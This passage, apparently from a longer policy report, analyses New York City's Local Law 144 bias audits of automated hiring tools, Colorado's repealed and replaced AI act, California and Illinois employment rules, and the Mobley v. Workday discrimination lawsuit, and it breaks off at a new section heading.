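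Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games, had processed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. In the pooled data, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group studied fell below 0.8. They then calculated the ratios for each position, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 11% of the remaining positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after correcting for the false alarms that so many tests produce. The positions with adverse impact had received roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

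The applications show that a tool can look acceptable in a pooled audit while many of the people it screens face a gap that federal guidelines would flag. They don't show how often audits under the New York law conceal such gaps, because they came from many countries and predate the law's enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, as US employment guidelines already do, and note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate measurement.

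If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which need not come from real applicants. The City of New York has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from and why the auditor needed it. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, had asked DCWP whether simulated data would be acceptable, and the final rule does not exclude it. An employer with enough historical data can't switch to test data, but one that never asks applicants about sex or race may be able to, and could then meet the law's requirements without learning how the tool treats its own applicants.

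The auditor therefore has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rule also lets the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Future of Privacy Forum asked for professional standards for auditors, but the city has no process for approving auditors. It does bar anyone from auditing a tool they helped to develop, distribute or use, and anyone who works for the vendor or employer or has a significant financial interest in either.

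Auditors were uneasy about this freedom. Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments and the experiences of audit providers. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the providers had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that bad actors would use the room for interpretation to cherry-pick favorable results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratio among the law's problems. They work for the audit company Eticas.ai and built software to automate these audits, so they have an interest in how the rules develop, but their criticism matches what auditors told Groves and colleagues.

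### How rulemaking narrowed the law

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP had to decide what this means, and its final rule covers a tool only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people

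An employer that ranks applicants by a software score, experience and education needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each. It doesn't need one if the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each, even though the score may determine who gets an interview in thousands of cases. An employer that weighs all three equally is also exempt, because the score does not outweigh the others.

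The September 2022 draft also covered outputs that "modify" a human conclusion, for example by moving an applicant from the top of a recruiter's list to the middle. DCWP removed that word in December. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, objected in a comment that the exceptions "threaten to swallow" the law. It predicted that employers would describe any use of software as part of a holistic judgment in which no factor weighed most, and that outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The firm wanted DCWP to restore "modify" and drop the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion.

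Data & Society argued that the rule misunderstood how companies hire. In most commercial systems, software sorts and scores applicants, and a person chooses from those near the top. Data & Society suspected that the rule would therefore leave most job seekers scored by an algorithm unprotected. This may overstate the gap, because the law covers early screening as well as final decisions. If a recruiter never opens the lowest-scoring applications, the employer has arguably rejected those people on the score alone. But the rule does not explicitly address this case, and an employer wanting to avoid an audit can say that its recruiters are free to look at everyone.

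Business groups thought the draft was still too broad. The US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to keep only the first test, so that the law would cover a tool only if the employer considered nothing else. It also asked DCWP to restore an earlier definition of an independent auditor, which excluded people involved in using or developing the tool but did not mention financial interests. It argued that the stricter definition would raise costs, and that without universal standards or certification nobody could be sure an outside auditor's methods were sound.

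DCWP rejected both requests. Its final rule also covered more software than earlier drafts, which had applied only to software whose makers refined it with particular machine-learning techniques, such as checking its predictions against data held back from training. Data & Society had complained that this condition would exempt simpler scoring methods, although they can be just as biased, and DCWP deleted it.

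The business groups nevertheless got much of what they wanted. Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues traced the definition of an AEDT and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age to industry lobbying. The definition matters more than any detail of the calculation because employers apply it first. An employer that concludes its software only informs a recruiter's judgment doesn't have to commission an audit, publish anything, notify applicants or tell the city how it reached that conclusion.

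## New York City's hiring law: compliance and enforcement

Nobody knows how many employers obey Local Law 144. DCWP keeps no public register of bias audits, and employers only have to post a summary on their own websites. Researchers who wanted to count the audits had to look for them one employer at a time.

### Searching employers' websites

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They checked 391 employers for a published audit and a notice telling candidates about the software, and found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

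Surveys at the time suggested that AI was already common in recruitment, so these numbers look very low. But Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other employers of breaking the law, because there are several lawful reasons for finding nothing. An employer may not use an AEDT, or may have concluded that its software falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows, or posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Other explanations, which an outsider can't distinguish from these, would be violations. An employer could be using a tool without having heard of the law, or while still searching for an auditor, or it could have an audit and have decided that publishing it was too risky.

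Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer in null compliance is either obeying the law or breaking it, but the public can't tell which. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Sending more students would not have helped much, because whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives the software's score, and only someone able to question the employer about how it hires could find that out.

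Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fines for using an unaudited tool all year. A low published ratio can serve as evidence in such a lawsuit, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish because a city requires it. A company that is unsure whether its software is an AEDT may therefore find it safer to publish nothing.

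The published audits may therefore be unusually favorable. Wright and colleagues collected 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. They suggest this may be because employers are free to decide whether the law applies to them. If employers with good numbers are more willing to publish, the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

In a longer search that began in July 2023, Gerchick and colleagues' team of six spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking through careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations between July 2023 and early November 2024. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, so the team counted 116 separate audits. All of them dealt with hiring and none solely with promotion, which the law also covers.

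The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The figures are not directly comparable, because some of this software may only store applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York City. Still, it would be surprising if so few of them used a tool that the City Council had meant to regulate.

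Job seekers are even less likely to find the audits than a team of researchers. Wright and colleagues explain that the law was supposed to work partly by letting applicants avoid employers whose software seemed unfair, which would give employers and vendors a reason to improve it. To avoid an employer for this reason, an applicant has to find the audit, understand it and have another job to apply for.

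Published audits can disappear too. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The team had to leave one report out of the study because it disappeared before they had checked its data.

### What the published audits contained

Some of the problems in the 116 audits appear to break the city's rules, but most do not. The table lists Gerchick and colleagues' main figures and whether the rules allow each practice.

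| Finding | Share of audits | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Yes |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% | Yes, if the audit states how many |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% | Yes |
| Date of the tool's first use not found | 86% | No, the employer must disclose it |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | No, if the auditor follows the definition |

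The 53% figure is compatible with the 96% in *Null Compliance* because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. Even if 4% of ratios are low, many audits will contain one. For the same reason, the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Chance alone can also put a very small group below 0.8.

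All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women. Gerchick and colleagues treated each type of comparison as a separate set of results, and 23% of the sets had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern in which groups did well or badly.

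An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the auditor is supposed to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Such ratios generally occurred because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a second group and 45% of a third. If the auditor uses the small group as the comparison, the third group's ratio is 0.75. If the auditor considers that group too small and uses the second group instead, the third group's ratio rises to 0.9 and the small group's becomes 1.2. The choice of comparison can therefore determine whether a reported ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold.

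About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants and 16% used test data. The team could not tell which kind the other 9% used. In some audits with test data, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so an audit based on them does not measure how the real tool scores people. Other test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

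Among audits that used real data, Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with identical results, which they call "silent duplicates". For example, reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same analyses. The team couldn't establish the cause of every duplicate, and they may be legal, because the law lets employers pool their data. But applicants reading an employer's audit will probably assume that it describes that employer's applicants, and they often can't tell how many of them it includes.

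The yearly requirement also produced less new information than it should have. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed an audit. Several of the new reports used more recent data, but others seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims about their results, as the critics of audit washing had warned. One audit used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of the people the tools had scored. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

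### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Missing data on applicants' race or sex matters more than most of these faults because it can change the impact ratio itself. The ratios leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those who had stated it.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Suppose a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and that another *x* applicants did not state their race. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected every one of them and highest if it had selected them all:

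s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

For example, suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and its impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.2, meaning the group had a higher selection rate than the one the audit named as most selected.

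For the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, this calculation put the lower bound below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios, although most of the published ratios were above 0.8.

The extremes are very unlikely. Applicants of every race leave the question blank, so all 50 will rarely belong to one group, and a tool that selects around 45% of the known applicants is unlikely to select all or none of the unknown ones. The extremes also can't be true for every group at once, because the calculation assigns the same 50 people to each group in turn. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unlikely to hold and offer the bounds as a demonstration.

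They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a fifth of the known applicants, it would get 10 of the 50 unknown applicants, and its ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%. The second figure is more useful, but it could still be too high or too low. For instance, people who expect discrimination may be more likely to withhold their race, and we can't tell from the published numbers whether they do. Both percentages are based on the worst case for each ratio and include ratios that were already below 0.8 when published, so neither is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule.

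The city could reduce this uncertainty without asking applicants for more information by requiring auditors to report how many of the people they left out were selected by the tool. Auditors now have to report only how many people they left out, though the employer already has the other number. If the audit in the example also stated that the tool had selected 22 of the 50, the group's ratio would be lowest if the group included all 28 rejected applicants and none of the 22 selected ones. Its selection rate would then be 40/128 and its ratio 0.63. The ratio would be highest, at 1.02, if only the 22 selected applicants belonged to the group. The possible range would therefore shrink from 0.53–1.2 to 0.63–1.02.

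Better reporting would not help much for the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Many audits include so few of them that if even a handful of applicants' race is unknown, the group's true impact ratio could be almost any value.

### The Comptroller's audit of DCWP

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's bulletin *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

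DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's information and complaint line, about problems with AEDTs. The operators misrouted 75% of the test calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The system did not record most of the calls as complaints about AEDTs, and the instructions for complaining online were unclear.

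These failures weaken the agency's argument that there was little to enforce. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led DCWP, had told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But before complaining, an applicant must learn that software scored the application, suspect that the employer should have had the software audited, and know that the city has a law about this. The complaint must then reach the right agency. Complaints would therefore probably be few even if many employers were breaking the law.

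The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the audits that employers had published. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has tested these potential violations in a hearing, and one company may account for several of them, so the number doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, given the difference between the two counts, DCWP was probably not checking very closely.

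According to DLA Piper, when DCWP decided whether the companies had complied, it did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such investigations or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had helped with the rules. Timko and Schmidt add that DCWP rarely took enforcement action and did not check whether employers had fixed their violations. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action.

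The 32 companies were also the wrong sample for judging how widely employers obey the law. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and DCWP took its sample from those lists. All 32 had therefore done at least part of what the law requires. By reviewing only these companies, DCWP could find a bad audit but not an employer that used an AEDT without any audit, which is the violation the law was mainly written to prevent.

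DCWP replied that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify the instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions, track each complaint to its conclusion, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. Its investigators would also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

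The recommendations that it resisted would have tested its belief that most employers comply. Timko and Schmidt list three that it declined:

- research into why it receives so few complaints
- a process for finding possible violations that nobody has complained about
- a full investigation of the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found

On the last of these, DCWP said it might review selected cases. It adopted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, so the partly adopted one is presumably among these three.

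Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues, including all those with silent duplicates. The law firm DLA Piper also has a commercial interest, since its bulletin advises employers to hire lawyers. But the two accounts agree on the main findings, and neither firm had an obvious reason to invent the agency's refusals.

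DCWP's complaint about resources is easier to accept. Mayuga told the Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for this law. The Council had assigned the law to an agency that mostly enforces rules on wages, schedules and consumer fraud.

### DCWP under a new commissioner

In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani became mayor and Samuel Levine took over DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Employers' lawyers expected the hiring law to get more attention. As of early December 2026, however, DCWP does not appear to have announced any investigation, fine or settlement under Local Law 144, or any change to its rule. It could have undisclosed investigations under way.

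DCWP was active elsewhere. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), delivered in March, reports 1,230 investigations and $47.5 million recovered for consumers and workers in the previous year. Most of the money came from a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over workers' schedules. By Levine's testimony in May 2026, DCWP had also announced settlements with franchisees of Dunkin' and Taco Bell and with several delivery apps, and had sued a storage company, a solar company and others. Neither testimony mentions the hiring law.

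DCWP acted in these areas without waiting for complaints. In February 2026 it sent warning letters to employment agencies about illegal fees for job seekers, after bringing three large cases against such agencies the year before. DCWP could send similar letters to large employers to ask whether they use an AEDT and, if so, where they have posted the audit.

Part of the difference may be that the agency can calculate what an employer owes underpaid workers, recover it and announce the amount, whereas an employer that fails to publish an audit owes the city a fine and no particular applicant can show a loss. Staffing may also matter, because the new budget authorized 561 positions, the most in the agency's history, but only 409 people were working there in May, fewer than in March. Levine planned to use the first new positions to carry out major new laws, which may not include Local Law 144,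 by then nearly five years old.

In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech at a law review symposium in April, Levine (2026) also argued against treating "more disclosure" as the solution when companies have far more power than individuals. The speech was about surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to decide what to charge each customer, and did not discuss bias audits. Levine accepted that transparency could be one tool but preferred clear limits of a kind that Local Law 144 does not set. One example was the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, which applies regardless of how an app's algorithm works.

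By autumn, the agency was talking more about AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine had outlined a strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, shortly before an October City Council hearing on AI. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's bulletin, listed algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their AEDTs. These are signs that enforcement could increase, but they aren't enforcement cases. As recently as August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, discussed the law under the heading "Enforcement Gaps".

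Local Law 25, in the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026), orders a study and a public report on how AEDTs and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could help if the researchers can get records from employers. If they have to rely on published audits, they will face the same difficulty as Wright and colleagues.

### Faults in enforcement and faults in the law

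DCWP could correct some of these problems without a new law. It could make sure complaints reach it, check each published audit against the rule, and contact employers whose audits are more than a year old. It could ask why a published ratio is above 1 or why the date of first use is missing. The 17 potential violations the Comptroller found are of this kind, and someone with the workbook could probably resolve many of them in a few days.

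Even perfect enforcement of the current rules would not fix most of the weaknesses in the audits. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the issues they found to non-compliance. An audit can follow the rules exactly and still have pooled data, missing applicants and low ratios that carry no consequences. Audits that use random scores are harder to classify, because an auditor who explains why historical data was insufficient and states where the scores came from may have complied, even though the audit is worthless.

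DCWP wrote many of these rules itself and could probably rewrite them. It could specify which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group, require test data to resemble real applicants, and make auditors report how many applicants whose demographics are unknown were selected by the tool. It could also return to a broader definition of when a tool "substantially assists" a decision, though employers would resist this and might challenge it in court. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a central public register in a standard machine-readable format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. Old audits would stay available. A register would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours, and would let DCWP see immediately who had failed to renew an audit. It is unclear whether DCWP could require all this by rule, and Gerchick and colleagues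 address their proposals to legislators.

Only the City Council could set a minimum impact ratio or add age and disability to the groups that the statute covers. Wright and colleagues also note that job seekers can't sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to DCWP alone. Vendors build most of the tools and hold much of the data that auditors need, but they are harder to regulate because many are based elsewhere and the city has authority only over employers in its jurisdiction.

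Whether null compliance is a fault in the law or in its enforcement depends on how far DCWP can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely uses it. The Comptroller seems more likely to be right, because DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing its resources, not a legal obstacle. If so, researchers still can't tell whether an employer that discloses nothing is breaking the law, but DCWP can ask the employer how it uses its software.

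The easiest companies for DCWP to target are those that have already published an audit, because the possible violations are on their websites. If DCWP fines only these companies, it will punish the employers that came forward and give the others another reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

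## Colorado, California and the Workday lawsuit: discrimination rules without yearly audits

New York City makes employers publish a number but attaches no consequence to it. By contrast, Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have let the state penalize companies that failed to guard against discrimination, without requiring an independent audit or the publication of most of a company's findings. California and Illinois extended their existing discrimination laws to AI. A private lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, relies mainly on federal statutes that long predate such software.

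### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado act covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in one. These included decisions about hiring, school admission, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects that nobody intended.

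Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases. A court asks what a sensible company would have done in the circumstances, so a company can meet the standard and still cause harm. For the employer whose résumé screener led to interviews for 30% of the men and 18% of the women, the gap alone would not have proved a breach. The state would also have had to show that a careful employer would have foreseen the gap and done more to prevent it.

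Companies that followed the act's requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for bias and what its known limitations were. Deployers had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and performance, as well as the risks of discrimination and what the deployer had done about them.

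These assessments would have covered things that New York City's bias audit leaves out, such as what the employer uses the score for and how it responded to a gap. But the deployer could have written the assessment itself, and having one would have helped protect the deployer from a penalty. The attorney general, but not the public, could have demanded a copy. How candid deployers were would probably have depended on how often the attorney general asked for copies.

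Applicants would have received a notice before the decision. After a rejection, the employer would have had to explain the main reasons, including how the AI system contributed, and let the applicant correct wrong personal data. The applicant could also have appealed, and a person would have reviewed the appeal where technically feasible. New York City offers rejected applicants much less. However, only the attorney general could have enforced the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Applicants could not have sued, so one who received a vague statement of reasons could have done little except complain to the state.

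### Repeal before the first assessment

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act in May 2024 but objected, in a letter to legislators, that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Federal employment law had restricted unintentional discrimination since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, but the Colorado act covered many more kinds of decisions and added yearly paperwork.

The 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The legislature first delayed its start date from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). The AI developer xAI then challenged the act in federal court in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce it that summer. By then a bipartisan committee of legislators had recommended a narrower law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing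 Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the recommendation to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act about six weeks before companies would have had to comply.

Colorado's replacement law applies to consequential decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies will have to give notice, keep records and provide human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law no longer requires yearly impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also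 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can still enforce the law and that the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation.

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this change as a move from a law about discrimination to one about transparency. That is fair, though discrimination by software is still illegal in Colorado because employers must obey federal and state civil rights law. The repeal removed the obligation to look for problems before anyone has complained. No company ever had to complete an assessment under the 2024 act, so Colorado's experience provides no evidence about whether mandatory self-assessment works.

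In early December 2026, neither Colorado law is in force. The attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by January 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, but held the hearing on the proposed rules only on October 26. At the hearing, business groups complained about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law. Mills wrote in October that enforcement was suspended because of the lawsuit. The suspension makes no practical difference until January because nobody has to comply before then. Enforcement will then fall largely to a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, who won election in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About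 Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

### California and Illinois: old law, new records

California's Civil Rights Council regulated automated employment decisions under an existing statute, the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Its regulations have been in force since October 1, 2025. They state that the existing prohibitions, including the one on disparate impact, apply when an employer uses an "automated-decision system", meaning a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The definition excludes ordinary spreadsheets and word processors.

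This definition covers software that only helps make a decision, so it is much wider than New York City's. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight and two other criteria 35% each is not covered by the city's law but would be covered by California's. California's law also protects more groups, including older people and people with disabilities. In one example from the regulations, a test that measures reaction time may screen out people with certain disabilities, so the employer may have to offer them another way to show they can do the job.

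For four years, employers must keep the data that goes into such a system, the results that come out, and any data used to customize it for them. But they don't have to publish any of this, so the records mostly help people who have already made a complaint.

The regulations make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but they do not require anyone to test. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, its results, and what the employer did about them.

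Suppose one employer tests its screener, finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, changes the cut-off and gets 0.9 on the next test. A second employer also finds 0.7 but changes nothing, and a third never tests. If all three are sued, the first can use its tests and the changed cut-off in its favor, while the second has produced evidence against itself. The third employer's failure to test counts against it under the regulations, but its lawyers may still think that having no result is less damaging than having a bad one. Until courts decide some cases, nobody knows how much weight they will give a missing test, and that weight determines whether the rule encourages or discourages testing.

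Illinois similarly amended its Human Rights Act. House Bill 3773, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 1, 2026, forbids employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It also forbids them from using zip codes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must give notice that they are using AI, but the law does not require an audit.

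### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. Employers use the platform to collect applications on their own websites, and some turn on features that compare or sort applicants. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 rather than suing the employers.

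Workday was hard to sue under the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability because those laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday looks like neither. On January 19, 2024, the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024). Mobley filed a new version the next month, adding the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

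Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can become an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as deciding who gets an interview, whether a person or a program does the work. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

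Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so nobody is liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor is liable as an agent. This is a persuasive reason to cover vendors that discriminate on purpose. It is less persuasive for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for an unequal effect that it neither intended nor knew about. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination for lack of facts, along with the employment-agency claim, leaving disparate impact as the main claim. The better reason to hold the vendor liable for disparate impact is that it can correct a fault for all its customers at once and is likely to know more than any of them about how the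 tool works.

At this early stage, Mobley only had to make the claim plausible, not prove it. The complaint described rejections that arrived in the middle of the night, including one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin compared the hundred rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants with Mobley's characteristics.

The comparison is generous. According to testimony reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each of 100 applications independently had that chance, the probability of getting no offer at all would be

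(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,700. That looks like strong evidence that something was wrong. But one person's applications aren't independent. They share a résumé, and whatever puts off one employer may put off the rest. People who apply for a hundred jobs are also disproportionately those whom employers keep turning down, and with so many applications there will be many such people of every race and age. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software made the decision, but the software could have been applying a lawful requirement. Mobley's experience was a good reason to let the lawyers look at the data, which is all that Lin had to decide.

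### From one applicant to millions

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). People have to sign up to join a collective action, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition. At this stage, the order meant only that applicants over 40 would receive a notice and could join. Workday had objected to the group's possible size, citing 1.1 billion rejected applications, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). Lin replied that if the claim alleged widespread discrimination, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about it.

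The order is based on the idea that Workday's recommendation system was a single policy applied to everyone, so a court could decide for all older applicants at once whether it disadvantaged them. Workday argued that it didn't recommend anybody. Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

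The case then moved slowly. In January 2026 Mobley's lawyers had to answer the judge's accusation of unreasonable delay, and said that the AARP Foundation, an advocate for older people, and others might join them, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports. Three rulings later in the year favored the applicants:

- On March 6, Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, and not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims. The trade publication HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite.
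- On June 22, Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed on the ground that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. One applicant's disability claim, which Lin had dismissed in March, also survived.
- In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately, as Law360 reports.

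HR Dive reports that in the June ruling, Lin was not persuaded by the argument that many of the applicants live outside California, because the law can protect a nonresident if the alleged violation has enough connection with the state. Many software companies have their headquarters in California, so if higher courts agree, applicants in states with weak protections could use California's law against those vendors. The March ruling is more vulnerable on appeal. A reversal would remove the federal age claim, the only claim that thousands of people have joined so far.

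On September 14, the applicants also asked Lin to certify classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. In one, Workday opposes the classes, which allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability and would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which by then had more than 15,000 members. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools treat any group unfairly.

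### What a lawsuit can find out

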